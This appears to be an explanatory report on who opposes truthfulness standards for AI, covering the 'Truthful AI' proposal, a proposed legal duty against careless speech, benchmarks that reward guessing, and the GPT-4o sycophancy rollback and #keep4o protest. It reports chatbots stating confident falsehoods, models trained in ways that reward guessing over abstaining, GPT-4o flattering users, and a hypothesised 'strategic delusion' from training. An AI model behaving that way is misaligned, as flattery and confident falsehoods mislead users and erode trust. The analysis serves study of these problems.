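# Who opposes truthfulness standards for AI, and why

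## What a truthfulness standard would require and who was expected to oppose it

A truthfulness standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a norm, contract term or law that requires AI systems to avoid false statements and provides some way to judge whether they do. Researchers were proposing such standards by 2021, before chatbots came into wide use. China drafted its own rules in 2023, and the United States did so in 2026. Hardly anyone defends false statements as such, but some companies and political actors oppose the standards because they have something to lose, and other people object only because they worry about who would do the judging.

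Chatbots have made errors even on simple, uncontroversial facts, such as when people can register to vote. Nevada has allowed same-day voter registration since 2019, but when testers asked five chatbots about voting in January 2024, four said that voters could no longer register in the last weeks before Election Day (Fortune, 2024). Nevada's Secretary of State, Francisco Aguilar, took part in the test and said that the wrong answers scared him, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. Those chatbots are long obsolete, but newer ones still make errors of this kind. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit research group, sent 2,400 prompts about voting in ten US states to the standard consumer models of six developers. ISD (2026) described the answers as often outdated,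 unclear and inaccurate.

States United's *AI and Elections* warns that a voter who relies on such an answer can miss a deadline or send in an incomplete application. A rule against such answers would benefit voters and election offices. The company behind the chatbot would have to keep up with the rules of fifty states and thousands of local jurisdictions or else let its product decline to answer, while a rival with better access to official sources would hardly be affected. The rule would also apply well beyond registration deadlines. Five of the twenty prompts that ISD wrote for each state concerned past controversies or disputed claims, and a party or a campaign might care a great deal about who decides which answers to those are false.

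### From lies to negligent falsehoods

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, worked out in detail what such a rule could look like. Most of them were at the University of Oxford, and one was at OpenAI. They separated two properties that everyday speech runs together. A truthful system avoids false statements, whatever it believes. An honest system says only what it believes, and so it can still be wrong. For any statement S:

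$$\text{Truthful}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

$$\text{Honest}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

A system that never says anything satisfies both conditions, so developers have to aim at useful answers as well as true ones.

Laws against human falsehood often depend on whether the speaker meant to deceive, but enforcing a ban on lying by AI would require finding out what the system believes. Evans and colleagues thought it unclear whether the systems of their day had beliefs at all, and a developer who wanted a lying system could build one whose inner workings nobody could interpret. They also noted that a system could say false things without lying if it believed them. If training rewards both honesty and some profitable falsehood, believing the falsehood is one way to earn both rewards. They called this strategic delusion, and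 a developer could even cause it on purpose. In a product made of many connected models, perhaps no single part says anything it disbelieves, much as a company's spokeswoman can sincerely repeat what her colleagues know to be untrue.

A rule against harmful falsehoods avoids the question of whether a system believes what it says, but a judge would have to trace a statement's effects. The judge would also miss harm to the many people who never learn that a system misled them.

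Evans and colleagues therefore proposed to judge the statement itself, regardless of the system's reasons for making it. Because the judge will not always know what is true, the rule covers statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The system will not always be able to know either, so the rule is limited to statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as likely to be false, given the information available to it and the abilities of AI at the time. They call these statements negligent falsehoods.

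In their example, an AI system that sells hats tells customers that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the part known as UVB. The system was negligent if almost every other system built for similar work would give a more accurate answer about the hats or say that it did not know. The system is compared with others because a company could otherwise escape the rule by deploying a weak system.

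In the Nevada example, four of the five chatbots made the same mistake, so anyone judging them only against their peers would have found the mistake normal. Evans and colleagues foresaw that systems in one field might share errors, and suggested that evaluators could train benchmark systems for comparison. A statement would then count as negligent if the evaluators and the benchmark both scored its accuracy below a set threshold. Evans and colleagues would also hold a developer responsible for failing to give its system information the system should have had, which surely includes a registration rule more than four years old.

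The rule is deliberately narrow. It allows misleading people with true statements and almost never requires a system to speak. A system that is unsure can decline to answer or say that it is unsure. On questions that no judge knows how to settle, such as how minimum wages affect employment, a system would have to hedge its claims to pass. Even the claim that the Earth is flat would pass if the system presented it as its own impression and added that almost every scientist disagrees. Penalties would rise steeply with the severity of the falsehood.

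### Who would judge, and at what cost

The proposal offers two ways to apply the rule: certification, which tests a system for truthfulness before its release, and adjudication, which judges particular statements after a system has made them and penalizes violations.

A certifier needs full access to the system and a guarantee that the company will deploy the same version that was tested. If a system states one negligent falsehood per thousand inputs, evaluators need thousands of inputs just to estimate the rate, and they still cannot be sure that a system that behaves well in testing will behave well with the public. An adjudicator avoids that problem by judging real conversations, but it needs records of those conversations with their context and the capacity to handle a large volume of complaints. A certifier could abuse its power by holding back new designs it did not understand or by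 requiring systems to be indoctrinated in some approved view, and an adjudicator under political control could censor individual claims.

Either arrangement could be optional or mandatory. In an optional scheme, developers would seek a certificate to display, and the scheme would depend on customers wanting truthful products. A mandatory standard would bind every system in some domain, such as an app store, an industry like travel sales, or a whole country. The broader the domain, the more people can rely on any system they meet without looking for its certificate, and the more damage a bad rule can do. Breadth also affects who has a reason to fight a standard, because a developer can ignore a certificate it doesn't want but can escape a national law only through the legislature or the courts.

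The rule would be intolerable if applied to people, because it could penalise white lies, jokes without a warning and any confident remark that experts consider probably false. Evans and colleagues thought it would do less harm if applied to AI. AI systems might come to make fewer mistakes than people do, and some developers might build systems that cannot lie even when told to by the person or organisation they speak for. Evaluators could record and check everything a system says, which would be constant surveillance if done to people. Society may care less about protecting an AI system's freedom to lie than a person's. Evans and colleagues also saw more need for a special rule, because the ordinary restraints on lying are weak for AI. An AI system need not care about its social standing, and a firm that automates its lying no longer needs employees who might expose it.

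These reasons are not equally strong. Recording what a system says was practicable from the start, though it raises privacy questions. Superior accuracy was a forecast, and Evans and colleagues admitted that nobody yet knew how to build systems that would consistently meet a high standard. ISD's 2026 results suggest that widely used models still fall short even on practical questions with official answers. Evans and colleagues would set the standard according to what AI can do at the time, low at first and higher later, so that it does not make most uses of AI too expensive. If regulators did that, objections about cost would become disputes over how high to set the standard.

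### The expected opponents

Evans and colleagues considered why anyone would oppose truthfulness standards if the benefits are so large, and began with people who simply think high standards are a bad idea. Some may expect too much harm to society, through the expense and the loss of useful falsehoods, such as those that shield a whistleblower's identity, keep a disturbed patient from harm or support undercover police work. (Evans and colleagues would allow refusals to answer and a few supervised exceptions.) Others may believe that no system can meet the standard. Others may fear capture, in which a government, party or industry gains control of the body that judges truth and uses it for its own ends. And some people value free speech so highly that they would see the standard as an infringement, even though it applies only to machines.

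Other opposition may come from firms that expect compliance to put them at a disadvantage. If every competitor has to meet the same standard, customers eventually pay for compliance, but some firms will adapt more easily than others. Compliance would also be harder in some industries than in others. A car manufacturer that wants an AI system to state the average fuel consumption of its vehicles has an easy task, because anyone can check the figure. A public health agency that wanted an AI system to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne would have had a much harder one. Where penalties are heavy and the facts are unsettled, using AI at all becomes a legal risk.

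The most obvious motive is wanting to say things that the standard forbids. Some principals want AI systems to help them lie. Others want to say what they sincerely believe. For example, some versions of a high standard would stop an AI system from confidently asserting or denying that God exists, so both believers and atheists could find their own systems unable to state their convictions with confidence. These sincere opponents are easy to confuse with would-be liars, but a standard can accommodate them if they are willing to accept a caveat.

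Powerful actors may also fear what a truthful system would say about them, especially if the public has learned to trust it. Evans and colleagues imagined a system confirming that a Mr Jones has committed fraud, and compared his position to that of tobacco companies in the 1950s faced with the statement that smoking causes cancer. A governing party may want to keep its scandals quiet, and a corporation its environmental record. But some powerful actors would support a standard as long as it also bound their political opponents, even though they would rather have no limits on their own AI systems.

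If a standard rests on social norms, opponents can also undermine public trust in it. They get the opportunity when a supposedly truthful system produces a statement that much of its audience regards as false. Fox News similarly lost trust among Donald Trump's supporters after it called the 2020 election for Joe Biden.

On this account, people with a selfish reason to oppose a standard also have a reason to put forward the principled objections, and perhaps to believe them. A company whose product makes many errors can sincerely warn of a Ministry of Truth. We can't infer the company's motive from that argument, and the argument may be sound even if the motive is selfish, since a judge of truth really might fall into the wrong hands. Better evidence of an opponent's motive is what they would accept instead and under what conditions their opposition fades. The expectations of Evans and colleagues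 can be restated roughly as the following predictions.

| Expected party | What the standard puts at risk | What a real dispute should show |
|---|---|---|
| People who think the cost to society too high | Affordable AI, useful falsehoods | Objections fade if the bar is low or allows exceptions |
| People who think the standard unachievable | Fair treatment of developers who do their best | Objections cite error rates and weaken as systems improve |
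| People who fear capture | Open argument about what is true | They prefer optional schemes or several independent judges |
| Defenders of free speech | Speech without official correction | They object even to a competent and neutral judge |
| Firms that would comply less easily than rivals | Market position | Companies in one industry take different sides |
| Industries whose claims are hard to verify | Use of AI without legal risk | They seek exemptions or a lower bar for their own field |
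| Principals who want to lie | A cheap means of deception | They seldom say so, and work for narrow definitions or weak enforcement |
| Principals barred from stating sincere beliefs | A voice for their convictions | They resist mandatory caveats on disputed questions |
| Powerful actors who fear unwelcome truths | Office, reputation, sales | They attack particular answers, or the credibility of the judge |
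| Actors willing to bind themselves in order to bind opponents | Their own freedom to mislead | They support the rule while it constrains both sides |

### What early readers feared

The authors discussed their proposal online with readers in October 2021, and the readers' objections were mostly principled. The most common was that a truthfulness standard could be captured. One reader was most afraid of a well-meant version of the idea. Without a standard, the reader supposed, AI systems would say whatever kept people clicking, the public would notice, and only fools would trust them. But if politicians and chief executives liked the paper and founded prestigious bodies to certify AI as truthful, "truthful" might in practice come to mean faithful to the party line. The reader feared that wherever that line was plainly false, systems would be trained under political pressure either to deceive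 people or to believe the falsehood themselves, and that certification would lead more people to trust them.

The reader's argument raised the problem of strategic delusion again. Evans and colleagues had rejected a pure honesty standard partly because it could reward systems for believing falsehoods, and the reader argued that a truthfulness standard with a bad judge could do the same. They replied that some regulation was likely anyway, because new forms of deception would provoke it. They also doubted that the public would stay so wary. Systems that constantly state blatant falsehoods are of little use, so firms would make them fairly reliable on ordinary matters, and human charlatans already have devoted followers. The reader conceded that regulation was probably coming and that a version influenced by the paper might be better than the default, though perhaps not by much.

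The proposed safeguards did not persuade everyone either. The paper had suggested several separate judges, or decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia, open-source software projects and prediction markets. But critics already accuse Wikipedia and the universities of political bias, while open-source projects and prediction markets deal with questions whose answers become clear fairly soon. Nothing comparable corrects a mistaken view about why one social group fares worse than another. The paper's defenders replied that capture is a matter of degree and that most of what people ask, about chemistry or whether to rent a particular flat, has little to do with politics. Critics responded that a system trained on even slightly biased verdicts may no longer be trying to tell the truth, in which case its answers on chemistry can't be trusted either. Whether they are right depends on how far the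 effects of biased training spread, which argument alone could not settle without evidence. Another reader worried that separate judges would leave each ideology with its own certified AI. The paper's defenders could reply that a standard need not be compulsory and that users could choose among evaluators.

A longer critique concerned companies' incentives. Because harm is hard to trace, Evans and colleagues would scale the penalty to how false a statement is. A trivial slip and a falsehood worth millions to the company might then draw the same penalty. If regulators set the penalty high enough to deter the valuable falsehood, most AI would become uneconomic, and if they set it low, lying would remain profitable. Worse, the scheme would give any company, benevolent or not, a respectable reason to stay out. The company could say that it prefers to reduce harm directly and that degree of falsehood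 is a poor measure of harm. The critic had no evident commercial motive, but a company with one could make the same argument.

The same critic expected that a system forbidden to state falsehoods could still manipulate people through selected truths, insinuation or fiction, and that its audience would be less on guard. The paper's partial answer was what it called truthfulness amplification. A user can ask follow-up questions, such as whether a knowledgeable third party would consider the conversation misleading, and the system must then answer truthfully or arouse suspicion by refusing. This protects people who think to ask, but it does less to address the critic's remaining worry, about falsehoods that nearly everybody cherishes. If 95 per cent of people believed something false and could not bear to hear it denied, both the judge and any company whose AI denied it would come under great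 pressure to go along with the belief.

### A legal duty for developers

The main proposal to turn truthfulness into a legal obligation came three years later. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) were concerned more about small errors delivered in a confident tone than about strategic lies, and they called the problem careless speech. Text from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, counts as careless speech if it responds to a factual prompt, an average user would reasonably take it as truthful, and it has at least one of several defects. It may contain errors or inventions, rely on a single school of thought, omit vital context, give no sign of uncertainty, or cite sources that are missing, unrelated or wrongly summarised. In December 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot explained why the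 former British prime minister Boris Johnson had been indicted, although he never had been. It linked to a *Financial Times* story about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump, and had confused the two men.

The duty they want would require companies that provide language models to minimise careless speech. Developers would have to align their models with established fact, draw on a range of representative sources, report openly on how they do so and involve the public on contentious topics. No single public or private body would decide what is true. The University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation* would rank truthfulness above persuasiveness, helpfulness and profitability. Companies would have to disclose their training data and build fact-checking and confidence scores into their products.

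Wachter and colleagues found little in European Union law, as it stood in 2024, that already required this. The AI Act made companies tell users that they were talking to a machine, but that duty did not cover whether the machine's answers were right. The liability rules then under negotiation centred on concrete damage to identifiable people, whereas careless speech gradually damages shared knowledge. The Digital Services Act dealt chiefly with platforms that carry other people's content. The closest precedent was a German case that the chairman of a food supplement company brought against Google in 2011 because its autocomplete function added "fraud" and "Scientology" to his name. He lost twice, but in 2013 the Federal Court of Justice found that the suggestions had infringed his rights. The court reasoned that users expect such suggestions to have some real connection with the person,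 even though the software merely reflects what others have typed. But it required Google to act only after learning of a violation, and the case concerned a man's reputation, so the ruling does not establish a general duty to get things right in advance.

The proposed duty would require more than avoiding negligent falsehoods. An answer in which every sentence is true could still breach it by leaving out context or a rival school of thought. This partly addresses the complaint about selective truths, but it also gives opponents more to object to. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that observers can justifiably disagree about whether a given output is careless speech, and people who fear capture or companies that fear lawsuits could use that admission against the duty. They also expected the duty to conflict with providers' economic freedom, and argued that the law already restricts business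 to protect interests such as public health and the environment.

They call the trouble "largely a problem of incentives". Companies that build models for engagement and ease of use treat factual grounding as secondary, and the guardrails they add serve mainly to limit their own liability. Evans and colleagues had likewise doubted that the market would supply enough truthfulness, because customers cannot pay to avoid falsehoods they fail to notice, and much of the benefit of a truthful product goes to people other than the buyer. In remarks published by the University of Oxford, Mittelstadt warned that private efforts to stamp out hallucinations (false statements that no one designed the model to produce) let a few large firms decide which sources are reliable and ultimately what is true. A public duty would take away some of that discretion and require the firms to rank truth above helpfulness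 in products they sell largely on being helpful.

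## Rewarding "I don't know": the commercial cost to developers

A developer can make a chatbot more truthful without teaching it anything new, by having it decline the questions it would probably get wrong. Researchers call this abstention. Abstention makes the product look less helpful, so developers may fear losing customers.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025) argued that the industry was training its models to guess rather than say "I don't know". Three of the four researchers who wrote it were at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

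Part of the trouble begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word from a huge amount of text. Models learn spelling well because it follows regular patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. Kalai and colleagues compared producing valid statements with the easier task of telling valid statements from errors. They proved that, under certain conditions, a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on the easier task. Their result for arbitrary facts implies that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

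These results apply only to a model that has had no training beyond pretraining. Kalai and colleagues pointed out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. This weakens the objection that nobody could meet a truthfulness standard. A developer can always meet one by having its model abstain often enough, so the dispute is mostly about how much business the developer would lose.

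### How tests reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train their models further, partly to remove errors, and choose between versions by their scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right, even a 1-in-365 guess at someone's birthday, therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine worked this way. The tenth gave some credit for admitting ignorance, but its rubric could still rank such a reply below a fair answer with invented details.

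They proposed to penalise wrong answers and to tell the model the penalty in the question itself. For a chosen confidence threshold *t*:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for a right answer} \\ 0 & \text{for "I don't know"} \\ -\dfrac{t}{1-t} & \text{for a wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

A model that answers with probability *p* of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A guess made with 60 per cent confidence then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and the model should abstain. At 80 per cent confidence the average is +0.2, and it should answer.

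The threshold puts a number on what Evans and colleagues called "unacceptably likely" to be false. The right threshold is higher for questions about drug doses than for pub quizzes, but a regulator who wanted a single rule for all chatbots would have to choose one in between.

In a post accompanying its paper *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it had published earlier.

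| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two percentage points on accuracy, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of a twentieth of a point per wrong answer is enough to reverse the ranking. With a penalty of one point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51, both below the 0 that a model would score by declining every question.

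OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* described the ideal as answering as many questions as possible with as few errors as possible. But developers often quote only the accuracy figure.

### Would customers leave?

Wei Xing objected on commercial grounds in The Conversation in 2025, arguing that people who often hear "I don't know" may leave for a chatbot that always answers, and that a model needs more computing power to measure its own uncertainty.

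The point about computing power is partly right. One simple way to reduce hallucinations is to have the model answer twice, check whether the answers agree, and abstain if they don't, which takes three runs instead of one. But OpenAI argued that recognizing the limits of a model's knowledge takes much less computation than making it accurate. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

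Some of the improvement may also cost developers almost nothing. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) describes a study by the marketing firm First Page Sage in which a single instruction to flag uncertainty reduced hallucinations by 26.9 per cent. Web search combined with longer reasoning brought the rate down to 8.6 per cent, but both use more computing power, so further gains seem to cost more.

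Evidence about customers is more indirect, but it supports Xing. Customers notice every refusal but miss many errors. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Misinformation Review, warned that users may rely on a chatbot in the mistaken belief that it works like a traditional source of information. Such users would be unlikely to reward a company for calibration, the match between how sure a model sounds and how often it is right. Many users also like a chatbot that agrees with them, which gives developers another reason to avoid unwelcome replies.

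The market might instead richly reward a chatbot that stopped making things up. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* assumed it would, and called it surprising that the industry had made only moderate progress in the three years since ChatGPT appeared. The problem may just have been hard, but OpenAI already had a model that made about a third as many errors as its predecessor on SimpleQA, and that model looked slightly worse on the usual measure.

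Business customers have more reason to care, since they may bear the cost of a wrong answer, including any legal liability. Harvey, a company that sells AI for legal work, helped the testing firm Artificial Analysis revise a benchmark of 120 legal tasks. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page describes the revised benchmark as giving no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. Companies also sell software that checks AI output for errors, and Blake named Braintrust and Confident AI. Neither fact shows that businesses want a model that abstains more, since they may prefer one that always attempts the task and then pay someone else to catch the mistakes. Xing's objection therefore looks strong for consumer chatbots and weaker for professional tools, though it still applies to them.

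### The risk of moving first

A developer that believed in calibrated answers might still hesitate to offer them before its rivals did. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper published in Nature, gives a measure of what that developer would lose. The researchers put 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models, with and without a fix in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The net score below is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and the share of wrong answers follows from the other two figures.

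| Model | Right, before and after the fix | Wrong, before and after | Net score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The fix removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors. It also lowered every model's accuracy, because the models withheld some answers that would have been right. Before the fix, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate. If only OpenAI had adopted it, GPT-5 would have fallen seven points behind while giving less than a third as many wrong answers as Grok 4. If only xAI had adopted it, Grok 4 would have fallen thirteen points behind. Neither company had a reason to adopt the fix first if it expected customers to judge models by accuracy.

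A rule that bound both companies would remove that risk, since no customer could leave for a rival that was still free to guess. But it would not restore the tie, because GPT-5 leads by six points when both models have the fix. xAI could therefore object even to a rule that applied equally to everyone. Google, by contrast, could have adopted the fix alone and kept its lead. Kalai and colleagues ran the models on default settings and did not mean to compare companies, so these figures only illustrate how the costs might differ between developers.

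Kalai and colleagues hoped to solve the problem by changing the tests rather than the law. If customers looked at the net score, OpenAI would gain by acting alone, since its score would rise from 5 to 28. The Nature paper also tested open rubrics, in which the question states how the tester will mark the answer. With an open rubric, the fix improved every model's score at every penalty tested. Scores improved even with no penalty, because the model was then told never to abstain and used its two attempts to pick the better answer. So a developer could keep a high accuracy score and still sell a cautious product.

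Better tests would only partly answer Xing, however. Kalai and colleagues acknowledged that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their questions, and users who dislike refusals will not return because a benchmark has improved. An industry agreement might do more. Evans and colleagues had suggested that large technology platforms could write their own truthfulness standards and set up bodies to certify compliance. But a firm whose model gains customers by guessing would have the strongest reason not to join such an agreement.

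### Why some firms would find compliance harder

A common threshold costs a developer more if its model can reliably answer fewer questions. A model that can reliably answer 80 per cent of its users' questions has to decline the other 20 per cent, while one that can answer 40 per cent has to decline 60 per cent. The second model's developer would have to sell it in competition with the first.

Weaker models may also be worse at choosing which questions to decline. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of four small open models, which were told the scoring rule. The models had three to eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), while the largest models have a trillion or more. At a threshold of 0.75, all twelve scored worse than a model that always abstains. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the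 average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were responding to the wording and almost ignoring the threshold. When forced to answer, they were right on 35 to 61 per cent of the questions, so at 91 per cent abstention they were declining many questions they could have answered correctly.

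Moon also tried applying the threshold from outside. The model estimates the probability that its answer is right, the tester corrects that estimate against questions with known answers, and the user sees the answer only if the corrected figure is above *t*. At a threshold of 0.5, this clearly beat the "I abstain" line, provided the correction came from the same kind of questions. At 0.75, when Moon worked out the correction on one quiz collection and applied it to another, the result was worse than the "I abstain" line. To comply this way, a developer would probably need checked answers from every field its customers ask about, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

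*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

A truthfulness standard does not always favour the biggest firms. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (June 2026) compared how often several models gave a wrong answer, rather than no answer, when they failed to give a right one. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did so 28 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had greater overall ability. The rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open Chinese model, was 94 per cent. Correcting a model's tendency to guess costs a developer less than improving its knowledge. Small firms have more to fear from a standard that also requires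 a system to be useful, for instance by setting a minimum share of questions it must answer.

### What has changed since 2025

Tests that penalise wrong answers are now more prominent. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. The final score ranges from −100 to 100. Models have to answer from memory, without searching the web, so a chatbot with search should do better in practice. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 67 on a version revised to remove questions that had become too easy.

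Stated policies have moved the same way. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic has reported a net score in its model documentation that subtracts one point for each error.

Products have not always followed the policies. OpenAI, whose researchers had explained why accuracy scores encourage guessing, released GPT-5.5 two days after the Nature paper came out, as Live in the Future noted. The model answered 57 per cent of the test's questions correctly, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 86 per cent of the time, so it was wrong on about 37 per cent of all the questions and declined only about 6 per cent. Later OpenAI models seem to be better. Blake reported that GPT-6.1 Terra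 had reduced the rate of factual errors on the company's internal tests from 53.6 to 16.7 per cent, which still leaves an error in one response out of six at its low reasoning setting.

Google changed course more sharply. In November 2025 The Decoder reported that when Gemini 3 Pro did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than 81 per cent of the time rather than declining to answer. Artificial Analysis puts the figure for Gemini 4 Argon at 4 per cent. Google made this change within about a year, which makes it harder for any developer to argue that such restraint is technically out of reach.

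Restraint still leaves more questions without a full answer, and the two companies have chosen to accept this to different degrees. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 per cent of the questions right, so its net score of 67 means that it gets about 12 per cent wrong and leaves only about 9 per cent without a full answer. Gemini 4 Argon gets at most about 4 per cent wrong, but its net score is no higher than 64, so it answers at most about two-thirds correctly and leaves roughly a third or more without a full answer.

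Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for errors. At a threshold of 0.5, each error loses one point, and Claude Fable 5.2 comes first. At a threshold of 0.9, each error loses nine points, so the same answers would give it 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, and Gemini 4 Argon would finish ahead if it got even a fifth of the questions right. Anthropic could retrain its model to abstain more, but the model would lose some right answers. Until then, both companies could support a truthfulness standard in principle and still have a commercial reason to fight over the threshold.

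## GPT-4o and users who prefer an agreeable chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had caused GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to flatter users. When OpenAI later retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, thousands of people protested. They were defending one product rather than opposing a truthfulness standard, but their demands suggest what users might resist in such a standard.

### The April 2025 update

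OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on the company's forum, a user complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and quoted the model as saying "You are divine and chosen". By Sunday night OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

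OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller account. Late in training, a model's replies are scored on several measures, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the model is trained to write more replies like those that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the new measure and other changes had together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy.

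The update did well in OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it followed the users' response and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good. OpenAI had in effect set itself a modest truthfulness standard and would judge its own compliance. An outside certifier who relied on customer satisfaction would also have passed the update.

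### The protest and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts that appeared on X with the hashtag #keep4o over the following week. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another told OpenAI, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

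OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, and paying customers could soon choose GPT-4o again, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

Many protesters talked about rights. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai found language about rights in 28 per cent of the posts that mentioned losing a choice and in 15 per cent of the others. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52 per cent. Posts about grief and betrayal showed no such pattern. The sample came from only 381 accounts, and Lai treated the link as an association. The campaign, however, later cited it as proof that the uprising had been mathematically predictable. The link suggests that users would be angrier about a rule that took a model away without warning than about one that let them keep some choice.

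In September, users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes answered with a different model from the one they had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that it could switch models mid-conversation on "sensitive and emotional topics". OpenAI presented this as a safety measure. It was closer to what a regulator might require than any other decision the company made in this period. Users objected even though they still had access to GPT-4o.

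### The campaign against retirement

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered more warmth and control over style. That share amounts to about 800,000 of some 800 million users, but the campaign disputed the percentage because most of those users had free accounts and could not select GPT-4o.

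Far fewer people joined the protest. By October 2026 the main petition had 23,930 signatures, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). A petition to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, had 472. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in February, bringing hundreds of paper cranes.

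The demands changed over time. In February the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called for "immediate restoration of legacy access", the release of the weights and a signed public apology. It rejected the charge that GPT-4o was "excessively flattering" and described the model as a "cognitive bridge" for neurodivergent people. In May the #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026) proposed a "Legacy Tier", an extra subscription with a daily limit on use. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked for the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least a promise not to delete them. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not replied. Software companies can still build GPT-4o into their own products until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

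The largest study of the protest, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. The percentages below are based on posts that made a specific demand or gave a reason, and a post could count under more than one heading.

| What users demanded | Share | Why they wanted GPT-4o | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain itself and take responsibility | 46% | Trust, emotional support or a relationship | 37% |
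| Access to GPT-4o | 42% | Its style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| An end to model switching and limits on behaviour | 21% | Users' rights | 29% |
| More control over which model they use | 20% | No equivalent replacement | 28% |

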